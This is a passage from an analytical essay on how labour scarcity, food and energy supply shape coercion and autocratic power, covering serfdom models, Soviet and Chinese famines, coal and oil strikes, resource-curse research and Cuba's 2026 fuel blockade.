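His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow spent 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. It couldn't pay for enough soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates to live off. But Russia was also conquering the Volga region, and peasants left the old central provinces for better soil there. This left the soldiers with too few people to work their land. Over several decades, the government took away the peasants' right to leave.

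Great magnates favoured free movement for peasants, because they could offer protection and privileges and often lured peasants away from soldiers' smaller estates. The magnates' power declined in the sixteenth century, partly because Ivan the Terrible attacked them. Some peasants wanted their neighbours to stay, because each village owed its taxes collectively. When one family left, the others had to pay its share until the next census.

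Domar acknowledged that free land doesn't produce serfdom by itself. The American North had plenty of it and became a region of family farms. A government also has to decide to restrict people's movement, and Domar conceded that his model doesn't explain when it will. Nor could he establish whether peasants in Poland-Lithuania had migrated before serfdom or fled because of it.

The theory also has an unpleasant implication for how serfdom ends. An owner gains from freeing a slave and hiring a free worker only if

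$$P_f - P_s > W_f - W_s$$

where $P_f$ and $P_s$ are what the free worker and the slave produce, $W_f$ is the free worker's wage and $W_s$ is the cost of keeping the slave alive. Suppose a free worker produces 12 sacks and a slave 10, while the wage is 8 sacks and a slave's keep costs 5. Hiring the free worker brings in two more sacks but costs three more, so the owner keeps the slave. If population growth pushes the wage down to 6, the free worker costs only one sack more, and the owner does better to hire him. Domar wrote that slaves in such a country "become free provided they stay poor".

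### What scarcity does to the landlord and the worker

Scarce labour makes a captive worker more valuable to a landlord, but it may also give the worker better options elsewhere. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects together.

In the model, a landlord meets a worker and chooses a level of "guns", $g$. This stands for anything that makes refusing his terms more painful, such as guards, friendly courts or taking away the worker's documents. The worker can refuse and receive $\bar{u} - g$, where $\bar{u}$ is the value of her best alternative elsewhere. If she accepts, she chooses her effort $a$, which is also the probability that the work succeeds. Success yields $x$ units of output, which sell at price $P$ each. When the landlord pays a wage only after success, his profit is

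$$a(Px - w) - \eta\chi(g), \qquad w = \bar{u} - g + k(a)$$

Here $\eta\chi(g)$ is the cost of the guns. The wage $w$ is the lowest that will keep the worker and get her to exert effort $a$, and $k(a)$ is the part of the wage that depends on her effort.

One more unit of coercion lets the landlord cut the wage by one unit. He pays the wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability $a$, so he saves $a$ on average. Workers who put in more effort succeed more often, so he gains more from coercing them. A higher crop price makes effort more valuable to the landlord, so he coerces more. If the worker has a better alternative, effort is more expensive to obtain, so the landlord settles for less of it and gains less from coercion.

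When labour becomes scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. Towns and other employers also need workers, which gives farm workers better alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that scarcity increases coercion only if its effect on the price of output is larger than its effect on workers' alternatives.

The table gives an example with one unit of output, guns that cost $g^2/2$, and effort that costs $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. With these assumptions, the landlord's best level of coercion equals the price minus the value of the worker's alternative.

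| Situation | Price of output | Worker's alternative | Coercion | Worker's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before labour becomes scarce | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Scarcity mostly raises the price | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Scarcity mostly improves the alternative | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the worker is worse off even though she has a better alternative than before, because the landlord has spent more on stopping her from taking it. In the third row, scarcity makes her better off.

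Widespread coercion also makes escape less attractive for all workers, because any who run away may end up with another landlord who coerces them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to a landlord who will then coerce them more. This limit on coercion may explain why forced labour is common in simple, exhausting work and rarer in work that needs particular skills.

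### After the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1346 killed a large part of the population and made labour scarce from England to Poland, so it is a natural test of these theories. Serfdom continued to decline in western Europe, but landlords in the east later imposed a harsher version, which historians call the second serfdom.

Domar's hypothesis fits eastern Europe but not western Europe, while the opposite theory, which historians such as Michael Postan proposed, fits only the west. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes that theory as holding that the plague weakened serfdom by leaving empty holdings that peasants could move to. According to *Contagious coercion* (2023), the historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that scarcity alone could not explain why the two regions went different ways, because both had lost a comparable share of their people to the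 plague.

Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use for England after the plague. He suggested that landlords could not agree on whether peasants should be free to move, because an estate that had lost most of its workers would gain from this, at least for a while, and one that had lost few would not. He thought Richard II's government was half-hearted about restricting peasants. He also considered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but the wool export figures he found did not support this.

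Acemoglu and Wolitzky can fit both regions into their model. Western peasants could go to towns, so labor scarcity improved their alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the loss of population in eastern Europe probably did more to raise farm prices than to improve what workers could earn elsewhere. The east resembles the second row of the table, and the west resembles the third.

This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to fit to two cases. If scarcity can push coercion either way, the model fits any outcome unless someone measures crop prices and workers' alternatives separately. The timing is also a problem, because Russian serfdom became established about three centuries after the plague, and Domar's account of it relies on later wars and migration. A proper test would need data on prices, town wages and peasants' legal status in many regions, before and after each loss of population.

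A worker's alternatives also depend partly on politics. A Russian peasant could treat empty land on the Volga as an alternative only as long as nobody brought him back. Under serfdom the landlords combined, although they were the stronger side and Emerson expected weaker parties to do so. A law against moving stops landlords from bidding for each other's workers, even if each landlord would like to. Farmers gained from the landlords' need for labour when landlords competed for workers, and lost when the state helped end that competition.

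### The Soviet and Chinese famines

The Soviet Union began forcing most of its peasants into collective farms in 1929, and China moved its villages into people's communes in 1958. These changes gave the two communist governments control of the harvest and made grain much easier to seize. Collective farms pooled the harvest under managers who answered to the state, and the state claimed its quota before the members got their share.

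The Soviet and Chinese governments wanted grain to feed their cities and to trade abroad for machinery, and both kept taking large amounts after harvests fell. Most estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 are between five and nine million, and most estimates for China between 1959 and 1961 are between 15 and 45 million. The great majority of the dead in both countries lived in the countryside. Ukraine, one of the Soviet Union's main grain regions, lost several million people.

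Growing food gave farmers so little protection partly because the state based its quotas on its own estimate of the harvest. Suppose a village needs 50 tonnes of grain to survive and the state takes 30% of the estimated harvest.

| Situation | Harvest the state believes in | Real harvest | State takes | Village keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Bad year, accurate report | 70 | 70 | 21 | 49 |
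| Bad year, last year's figure | 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Bad year, exaggerated report | 150 | 70 | 45 | 25 |

An accurate harvest report leaves the village with almost enough food, but an exaggerated one leaves it with half of what it needs, even though it has grown enough to feed everybody. The state collects more than it would in a normal year, so it can't tell from its own stores that the village is short of food.

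Chinese officials greatly exaggerated harvests because their superiors expected the new communes to produce record crops. When deliveries fell short, Chinese and Soviet leaders accused peasants of hiding grain and sent people to search for it. In early 1933 the Soviet government also stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region to look for food. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin intended to destroy Ukrainians as a nation or was willing to let any grain region starve to meet his targets.

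A ruler can depend on a harvest without needing the consent of the farmers who grew it. Farmers have the most leverage before sowing, when there is nothing to take. By the time the grain is ripe, they have already done the work, and soldiers can collect the grain without their consent. Farmers can burn or hide their crops, but they and their families also need them for food.

Rulers need farmers' consent again the next spring, because starvation weakens or kills the people who must sow the new crop. Farmers can also withhold care from their animals. During Soviet collectivisation, peasants killed a large part of the country's livestock to keep it from the collective farms. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's point about the limits of coerced labour, because animals need daily attention that is hard to force people to give.

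Both governments eventually made some concessions. The Soviet Union lent seed and food in 1933 and allowed collective farmers to keep small private plots. China reduced its grain collections, imported wheat and restored private plots in the early 1960s. Dependence on farmers did limit how much these governments could take year after year, but the limit took effect only after millions of people had died, and neither government fell because of it.

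### Measuring harvests automatically

Governments can now use satellites to estimate harvests without relying on local officials. In the 1970s, American government agencies used satellite images to estimate the Soviet wheat crop, about which Moscow released little information. The United Nations drugs office has used such images to estimate how much opium poppy Afghan farmers plant. Since 2023, the European Union has required its members to use regular satellite images when checking farmers' subsidy claims. Software can work out what is growing in a field from how its colour changes over the season, and can often detect mowing or ploughing.

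All of these programmes measure crops without confiscating food, but the same images could help a ruler confiscate it. In the example above, a village harvests 100 tonnes, reports 80, hands over 24 and keeps 76. If the government measured the real harvest, the village would hand over 30 and keep 70. Accurate measurement could also have saved the village whose officials claimed 150 tonnes, if the government had accepted the satellite estimate and reduced its quota.

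Satellite images help a ruler most with the crops that were already easiest to tax. They can show a wheat field and the week when it ripens. They can also show the leaves of a cassava plant, but a tax collector would still have to find out when the family digs up the roots. Satellites are worse at measuring what farmers keep than what they grow. Images cannot show how much grain is in a barn or under a floor, so somebody still has to search for it.

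Satellites do nothing to make farmers work. Unless machines take over the labour in the fields, a ruler still needs people to sow, weed and look after animals. A satellite can show him in spring that a village has left half its land unsown, but by then he may have lost part of that year's harvest.

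## Coal, oil and the power of those who supply energy

A strike at a power station can cut off electricity the same day, while a strike by farmers may not leave a ruler short of grain for months. Energy workers have sometimes used this speed to win concessions, and in Iran they helped bring down the monarchy, but other energy strikes have failed completely.

### What gives energy workers leverage

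The effect of a strike depends on how many workers the supply needs, whether they control a bottleneck, how long stocks last and whether fuel can arrive by another route.

Large numbers can help strikers or hurt them. A government can't easily replace 150,000 miners with soldiers, but that many miners also find it hard to agree on a strike and keep to it. The crew of a pumping station can agree to strike in an afternoon, but it is small enough that the police can identify every member and the owner can afford to pay them all very well.

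At a bottleneck, a few workers can stop the work of many others. If ten mines send their coal along one railway, the signalmen can cut off a city's supply even if every miner keeps working. Stocks and other routes then determine how long the city can hold out, as in the earlier example of a diesel embargo.

An energy strike may take a long time to affect surveillance directly. Cameras and police stations use so little electricity that a ruler who lost half his supply could still run them, if the grid let him cut off other users separately. The strike is more likely to hurt him by stopping factories and trains and by reducing his revenue.

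### Mitchell's argument about coal and oil

In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues that coal gave workers unusual power and that the move to oil took much of that power away. Until about 1800, nearly all energy came from crops, pasture, woods, wind and running water. These sources were spread over the land, so nobody could cut off much energy at once. Coal came from a few districts, such as South Wales and the Ruhr. By the end of the nineteenth century, railways and canals carried it to factories, ports and power stations, and large numbers of people worked at the main junctions.

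Miners were also hard to supervise. Traditionally, two men worked their own underground chamber and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Mitchell thinks many of their strikes were meant to defend this independence, as well as their pay and safety. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries did on average. Strikes often spread to the railwaymen and dockers who moved the coal.

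After the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, hired Mackenzie King, a labour expert who later became prime minister of Canada. King warned that closing the mines and railways would paralyse a nation "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". Mitchell believes this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage, which made workers less militant.

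Oil takes fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy, because underground pressure drives it to the surface. Those workers are above ground, where managers can see them. Pipelines and pumps replace most of the people who would load and haul coal. Oil also crosses oceans cheaply. Over the twentieth century, countries came to export about 15% of their coal, but from the 1920s they exported 60 to 80% of their oil. Tankers often left port without a final destination, so if workers at one oilfield went on strike, a company could send ships from another.

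Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid. For example, if all of a country's coal passes through one junction, a strike there stops the whole supply. But if five oilfields each supply a fifth of a country's needs and each can raise its output by 25%, any four can make up for the loss of the fifth, since 4 × 20% × 1.25 = 100%.

According to Mitchell, American planners after the Second World War wanted western Europe to switch to oil partly because this would weaken its miners. They used this argument to help justify spending scarce steel and money from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, on Middle Eastern oil. But Europe had other reasons to switch, including oil's falling price. Mitchell also reports that oil in 1970 cost a third of what it had in 1920, adjusted for inflation.

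He also denies that fuel alone determines politics. A junction gives workers an opportunity, but they still need organisation and allies to use it.

### Coal strikes in Germany and Britain

German miners won concessions from an authoritarian government by striking early in 1889 and again that December. Mitchell writes that the strikes shocked the new emperor, Wilhelm II, into dropping Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's hard-line social policy and supporting labour reforms. In March 1890 the emperor hosted an international conference that called for common standards in coal mining and limits on the employment of women and children.

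The strikes were probably not the only cause, because Wilhelm was also looking for ways to free himself from Bismarck, who left office that month. The concessions were also limited. The government became more willing to regulate miners' work, but the emperor kept control of the army and the appointment of ministers until 1918.

Britain's coal strike of 1984–85 shows what a government can do with time to prepare. Miners had beaten the previous Conservative government, led by Edward Heath. Their 1972 strike caused power cuts, and another dispute in early 1974 put much of industry on a three-day week. Oil was a poor substitute for coal that winter because Arab producers had just cut supplies and the price had risen steeply. Heath called an election over the dispute and lost.

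Margaret Thatcher's government gave way to the miners over pit closures in 1981, when coal stocks were low. It then built up large stocks of coal at power stations and arranged for more stations to burn oil. When miners struck in March 1984 over plans to close about 20 pits, winter was ending and demand for electricity was falling. Around 140,000 miners stopped work, but the union had held no national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Lorries moved coal that railwaymen refused to handle, and thousands of police kept pickets away from working pits.

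Suppose the power stations began with 16 weeks' worth of coal. With no other fuel, they would have run out in the summer. If working pits, imports, oil and nuclear power had replaced 70% of the missing coal, the stocks would have lasted 16 / 0.3, or about 53 weeks. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the government put so much effort into keeping the Nottinghamshire pits working. The strike lasted almost exactly a year, caused no general power cuts and ended without an agreement.

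The government came closest to losing when a much smaller group, the pit deputies, threatened to strike. Deputies were responsible for safety underground, and the law required them to be present whenever miners worked. Their union had fewer than 20,000 members. In autumn 1984 they voted by a large majority for a strike that would have shut the Nottinghamshire pits too. They called it off only after the coal board offered a new procedure for reviewing closures. In Emerson's terms, the government had found alternatives to most of its miners but not to the deputies.

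Britain was a democracy, so its government had to win over voters and couldn't simply shoot strikers. An autocrat can use more violence, but he still needs the coal to be mined. Stocks and substitutes would matter to him as well.

### Oil strikes in Iraq and Iran

Mitchell's own examples include several oil strikes, and most of them ended badly for the workers. During an uprising in Iraq in 1948, oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into two branches. K3 also supplied petrol to other pumping stations, so the union posted guards to stop any petrol from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food. The workers then set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but police trapped them in Fallujah.

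K3 was as effective a bottleneck as a railway junction, but the strike failed because the company could first cut off the supplies that the strikers themselves needed. The strike also did little to threaten the oil's consumers, who could buy from other countries.

Iranian oil workers did better in 1945–46. They held a series of strikes, including a three-day general strike at the Abadan refinery and across the oilfields. The government met their demands and then tried to crush their union.

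In the autumn of 1978, strikes spread through Iran's refineries and oilfields during mass protests against the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. The workers first demanded better pay and conditions, then soon added political demands, such as an end to martial law. Before the strikes, Iran had produced nearly 6 million barrels a day. The shah appointed a military government in November, and troops in the oilfields restored part of the output. Workers then walked out again, and by the end of December Iran had stopped exporting oil and was producing less than it needed at home.

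These strikers could also decide who got fuel. Iranians were queuing for heating oil in midwinter, which might have turned them against the strike. Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric leading the revolution, sent a committee to arrange for workers to produce enough for domestic use while exports stayed shut down. The opposition was now helping to run the country's fuel supply. The shah left on 16 January 1979. On 11 February the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell.

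The oil workers' strike was one of many pressures on the shah. Millions of people had demonstrated, bazaars and government offices had closed, soldiers were deserting, and he was ill with cancer. Nobody can say whether he would have stayed in power if the oil had kept flowing. But tens of thousands of workers, in a country of about 36 million, had stopped the government's main source of income within a few months.

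The flexibility Mitchell describes protects oil buyers. When Iran's exports stopped, importers turned to Saudi Arabia and other producers, though they paid far more. The shah couldn't replace his lost oil revenue in the same way, and he needed it to pay his army. Oil workers may therefore have little power over foreign consumers but a great deal over their own government, especially if it has few other sources of revenue.

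### Why a ruler with oil may not have to bargain

Oil income can also make a ruler less dependent on everyone else. According to the theory of the rentier state, taxpayers want a say in how the government spends their money, and the government has to listen because it needs that money. A government funded by oil can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to make demands. Hazem Beblawi, one of the theory's founders, defined a rentier state partly as one in which only a few people produce the rent and most are involved only in distributing or using it.

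The theory draws largely on the history of England and France, where subjects demanded representation when their kings tried to raise taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, also reports an objection from the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence of this pattern in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy. A tax revolt may make a ruler lower taxes without granting representation.

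Ross describes other ways oil could help a ruler. Oil money can pay for more patronage, such as public jobs and subsidies, and for more soldiers and police. Oil can also make a country richer without drawing many people into factory and office work. Some scholars believe such work makes people better able to organise and demand rights.

### Ross's evidence

To test the theory, Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, with 2,183 observations, each for one country in one year. He scored governments from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. In outline, his model was

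$$\text{Democracy}_{t} = a + b_1\,\text{Oil}_{t-5} + b_2\,\text{Minerals}_{t-5} + b_3\,\text{Democracy}_{t-5} + \text{controls}$$

where $t-5$ means five years earlier. Oil stands for fuel exports as a percentage of the economy, and minerals for exports of other ores and metals. The controls included income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the year. Including the earlier democracy score means that the model estimates how a country changed over five years.

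Ross's estimate of $b_1$ was −0.035. A country with oil exports worth 45% of its economy, about the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the 1990s, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Food and other farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money from crops goes to private sellers. The oil estimate shrank when he allowed for differences between regions, but it remained negative.

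The evidence on why oil had this effect is weaker. States that raised a larger share of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, but including this share in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes, so people either responded quickly or not at all. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but including this spending in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 6%.

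Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. This method removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past, so the original result could come from lasting differences between oil exporters and other countries. But many countries' oil exports and governments may change too little in 27 years for this method to detect a real effect.

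### The long-run challenge

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a much longer dataset to deal with this problem. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they criticised earlier studies for covering short periods and leaving out lasting differences between countries. They also argued that reliance on resources can result from politics. A dictator who ruins every other industry will rule a country that depends on oil, even if oil did not help him gain power.

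"Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used fixed effects on data from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. It also examined 53 resource-reliant states individually and classed 45 as either helped or unaffected by their resources, leaving eight that resources might have harmed.

Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data in *The big oil change* and pointed out that most of those two centuries contain very little information about oil. Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year, at 2007 prices, in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

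They also argued that before the 1970s most of the profit from oil in developing countries went to a handful of foreign companies. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and takeovers peaked between 1973 and 1976. If oil frees a ruler from depending on his people by providing rent, it should do so only once he collects that rent.

Between 1940 and 1980, countries above the $100 threshold became democratic at almost the same rate as those below it. After 1980, countries below the threshold did so at more than twice the rate of those above it, and at five times the rate when the threshold was $500. Andersen and Ross found a strong effect of oil after about 1980, even with fixed effects, and the result held for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990.

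They also showed why the list of 53 states proves little. Most of those countries became more democratic, but so did most of the world. Suppose oil states gained one point on a democracy scale while similar states without oil gained three. Looking only at the oil states would suggest that oil had done no harm.

Ross was defending his own earlier claim, though he used his critics' data. Some of the gap after 1980 may also have had causes other than oil. Soviet power collapsed in eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil, and no comparable change reached the Gulf monarchies. Fixed effects for countries and years don't control for a shock that affects only one region. Still, the long-run data no longer give a strong reason to dismiss the claim for the period that matters most today. Ross (2013) reviews later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes that there is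 robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

### Protection from other autocrats

Oil may protect authoritarian regimes mainly from takeover by rival authoritarian groups, such as factions of officers. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, separated this threat from democratization. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, they found that regimes with more oil income survived longer because rival groups were less likely to take over, not because democratization was less likely.

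As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a regime has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy and a 4% chance of losing power to rival autocrats. It will last 1 / 0.06, or about 17 years, on average. If oil money halves the second risk, the average rises to 25 years, although the chance of becoming a democracy stays at 2% a year.

Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships spent more on the military as their oil income rose, and they suggest that this may deter coups. If so, oil helps a ruler who has to arm people who could overthrow him. He can give them more money and better equipment, which makes them less likely to want to replace him.

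These results are hard to reconcile with Andersen and Ross's finding that oil has strongly inhibited democracy since about 1980. They may differ partly because the rival explanations count different things as a change. A country's democracy score can change by a few points while the same group stays in power, and it can stay the same when one dictatorship replaces another. Either way, a ruler with oil money has more to spend on staying in power, and the disagreement is mostly about who would otherwise have replaced him.

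The protection has limits. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), summing up earlier research, describes growing agreement that autocrats with oil wealth often struggle with violent challengers but easily suppress other opposition. Part of the reason may be that guards can keep a pumping station's crew at work but can't watch every kilometre of pipe. Mitchell writes that during the Arab revolt of 1936–39 in Palestine, British forces could break a strike at the port and refinery of Haifa but could not protect the pipeline that carried oil from Iraq.

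### Norway and other exceptions

In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet its democracy was in no danger. Norway had elected governments, independent courts and an effective tax service long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, so its government was already used to answering to taxpayers. Norwegians kept paying high taxes after the oil money arrived, and since the 1990s the government has put most of that money into a fund and spent only a small part each year.

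Norway was also rich, which could explain its success just as well. In Ross's model, oil does less harm to democracy in richer countries. A new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person were $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Botswana shows that a country need not be rich to keep holding elections after finding valuable minerals, which helps separate the effect of wealth from that of institutions. It was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit the next year. Non-fuel minerals made up 35% of its economy in 1994 or 1995, the highest share on Ross's list, yet it has held competitive elections since independence. One country can't settle the matter, and a single party won every election until 2024.

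Latin America fits the theory less well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, citing the political scientist Thad Dunning, reports that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies. One possible reason is that rich families often oppose democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. If oil pays for schools and clinics, those families have less to lose from democracy. Oil money can reduce the public's leverage over a dictator, but in a very unequal country it can also reduce the elite's resistance to removing him.

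### How oil rent concentrates dependence

A ruler who replaces taxes with oil rent still depends on people, but on far fewer of them. Suppose oil provides a share $r$ of his revenue and taxes provide the rest. If people withhold a share $h$ of their taxes and strikers stop a share $s$ of oil production, he loses

$$(1-r)h + rs$$

of his revenue, as long as the oil price stays the same. The table compares a ruler who gets 20% of his revenue from oil with one who gets 80%.

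| Oil's share of revenue | Loss if people withhold a quarter of their taxes | Loss if a strike stops 90% of oil production |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 80% | 5% | 72% |

Withholding a quarter of the country's taxes might take millions of people and would barely affect the second ruler, but a strike by tens of thousands of workers could cost him most of his income. The shah was close to this position, since oil provided roughly three quarters of his government's revenue. Nationalisation added to the danger by shifting more of the losses from a strike onto the government. When foreign companies kept most of the profit, a strike cost them more than it cost the local ruler.

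Rulers who depend on oil revenue have good reason to control oil workers closely. Saudi oil workers held a general strike in July 1956 and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. Aramco, the American company that ran the oilfields, identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. A ruler can also pay oil workers generously, or hire foreigners and send them home if they cause trouble. These measures cost little compared with the revenue they protect, because the industry needs so few people. Income from AI might be a similar kind of rent, from an industry with even fewer workers.

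## What happened to coercive states when fuel or food was cut off

A foreign government, like domestic strikers, can cut off a ruler's energy. The United States has been doing this since January 2026 to Cuba, a one-party communist state of nearly 10 million people. Cuba needs more than 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40,000, according to Infobae's *Las protestas en Cuba cayeron en septiembre* (2026).

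### Fuel and electricity in Cuba

Venezuela used to cover much of Cuba's oil shortfall with subsidised shipments. Those shipments stopped in January after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. On 29 January President Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on any country that supplied it with oil. Mexico, the other main supplier, sent nothing after that.

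CiberCuba's *Cuba on the brink of a massive blackout* (2026) reports that, according to Cuba's energy minister, Vicente de la O Levy, no fuel shipment arrived between December 2025 and the end of March. A Russian tanker then brought 100,000 tonnes of crude oil (roughly 730,000 barrels). At normal rates of use, this would have filled the gap between Cuba's production and its needs for about 12 days. It lasted about six weeks only because the country was using far less oil than usual.

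On 13 May a Cuban minister announced that the country had no diesel, fuel oil or reserves. Sherwood (2026), in *Cuba has run out of diesel and fuel oil*, reported that many Havana districts were without power for 20 to 22 hours a day. The whole national grid collapsed at least six times between January and early August, and Pérez, in *Observatorio Cubano de Conflictos documenta 663 protestas y denuncias en Cuba*, dates the eighth collapse to 18 September.

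Supply was no better in the autumn. At the end of October some areas had been without electricity for 70 to 89 hours in a row, according to Infobae's *Cuba se queda a oscuras* (2026). The table shows the state utility's forecasts for the evening peak in demand.

| Date | Power available (megawatts) | Demand (megawatts) | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 960 | 2,850 | 34% |
| 13 November | 900 | 2,800 | 32% |
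| 30 November | 1,090 | 2,850 | 38% |
| 1 December | 1,058 | 2,780 | 38% |

Cubadebate's *La UNE pronostica una afectación de 1.790 MW para el horario pico* (2026) gave a forecast of 1,790 MW in power cuts at peak hours on 30 November, which turned out to be slightly optimistic. The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) reports that the utility cut off some customers during all 24 hours of that day.

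The blockade is only one cause of these blackouts. About 40% of Cuba's electricity comes from seven old power plants that burn Cuban oil, and another 40% comes from small stations that need imported fuel, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The US cut Cuba off from the world’s oil*. Without the small stations, Cuba would still have had about 60% of its usual output if everything else had worked. It had much less in November, largely because the old plants kept breaking down. On 13 November an oil leak shut down the last working unit of the Ernesto Guevara plant while the country's largest plant was already out of service with a different leak, as Infobae's *La central Ernesto Guevara queda completamente fuera del sistema eléctrico* (2026) describes.

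elDiarioAR's *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* says that for decades the government put money into hotels, which stayed almost empty, instead of maintaining the grid. The share of investment going to electricity, gas and water rose from about 11% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, but by then much of the damage to the grid had been done.

Washington also deliberately left a large gap in the blockade. American companies may sell fuel to private businesses in Cuba, and they shipped more than 1.6 million barrels between February and August. The rules bar the Cuban state from receiving this fuel, but The Wall Street Journal found two state petrol stations operating in September. *US Fuel Sales to Cuba Fall 39% in September* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the independent Cuban news site 14ymedio says it has documented front men in private importing firms who pass fuel to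 government vehicles. In October, American officials said they had intercepted 90 cargoes bound for a sanctioned state company.

If one in twenty of those 1.6 million barrels reached the police, 3,000 patrol cars could each use 20 litres a day for seven months. The one-in-twenty share and the patrol car figures are invented, but they show why an embargo that cripples a country's economy may barely affect its police.

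### Protests and detentions

Two organisations publish monthly figures on protest and repression in Cuba. Both oppose the government, and they count different things.

Cubalex, a legal-aid group whose staff left Cuba in 2017 and now work from exile, counts protests and "repressive events" separately, drawing partly on social media. Its protest count includes pot-banging, road blocks and burning rubbish, but also anti-government posters and graffiti. Repressive events include detentions, threats, police summonses and the mistreatment of prisoners.

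| Month in 2026 | Protests (Cubalex) | Repressive events (Cubalex) |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | 242 |
| March | 229 | – |
| June | 253 | – |
| August | 94 | 280 |
| September | 35 | 298 |

*La crisis golpea a Cuba y dispara las protestas* (eju.tv, 2026) reports that Cubalex recorded 766 protests, 495 of them in Havana, and 410 arbitrary detentions in the first half of the year. June had the most protests of any month since the group began counting in 2022. Some protests were violent, including one in March in which protesters attacked a Communist Party office in the central town of Morón and a fire burned at its entrance.

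In-person protests in Cuba fell from 24 in October to 12 in November, while repressive acts stayed at 85 in both months, according to the Cuban Conflict Observatory's detailed list of events (Diario Las Américas, 2026). The Observatory, which belongs to an exile organisation called the Foundation for Human Rights in Cuba, confirmed 25 detentions in November. It also keeps an older count that uses a separate method, and it warns readers not to add the two together.

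Its older count also includes complaints and critical remarks. It reached 1,311 in May, close to the record of 1,333 set in December 2025, the month before the blockade began (CiberCuba's *Rolando Cartaya reports 1,311 protests in May across the Island* (2026) gives both figures). Cubans were therefore already very discontented before the blockade. The count was about 1,145 in both September and October, although far fewer people were protesting in the street than in June.

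Neither organisation can show why street protest declined. Blackouts in Havana still lasted more than 20 hours a day in the autumn, so improved supply was not the reason. The Observatory suggested exhaustion and the number of police on the streets as possible causes. Cubalex said it could not establish the cause from its monitoring. Both may also miss more events when the power is off, because mobile coverage fails and witnesses cannot send videos.

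In Cubalex's figures, the number of repressive events per protest rose from about three in August to more than eight in September. This rise may not reflect a harsher response to each protest, because nearly half of September's events involved people already in prison, whom guards can punish without using petrol.

A third monitor, the American conflict-data organisation ACLED, reports in *How are power outages fueling unrest in Cuba?* (Pellegrini, 2026) that fuel shortages, blackouts and their effects have been the main drivers of demonstrations since it began covering Cuba in 2018. Arrests continued through March and April.

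### What the Cuban police could still do

In the week the minister said diesel had run out, Havana residents reported large numbers of police vehicles in the streets. El Toque's *Blackouts, Police and the Streets Heating Up in Cuba* (2026) collected these reports and verified images of an arrest. This fits the earlier example of a ruler who rations diesel by cutting off everyone else, although nobody has published figures on how much fuel the Cuban police receive.

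Much of the policing needed little fuel. On 6 November officers surrounded ten homes to stop 14 people, including the journalist Yoani Sánchez, from attending a cultural event to which the American embassy had invited them. Police also fined or prosecuted protesters weeks or months after a demonstration, so once they had identified someone they could wait until they had petrol or go on foot.

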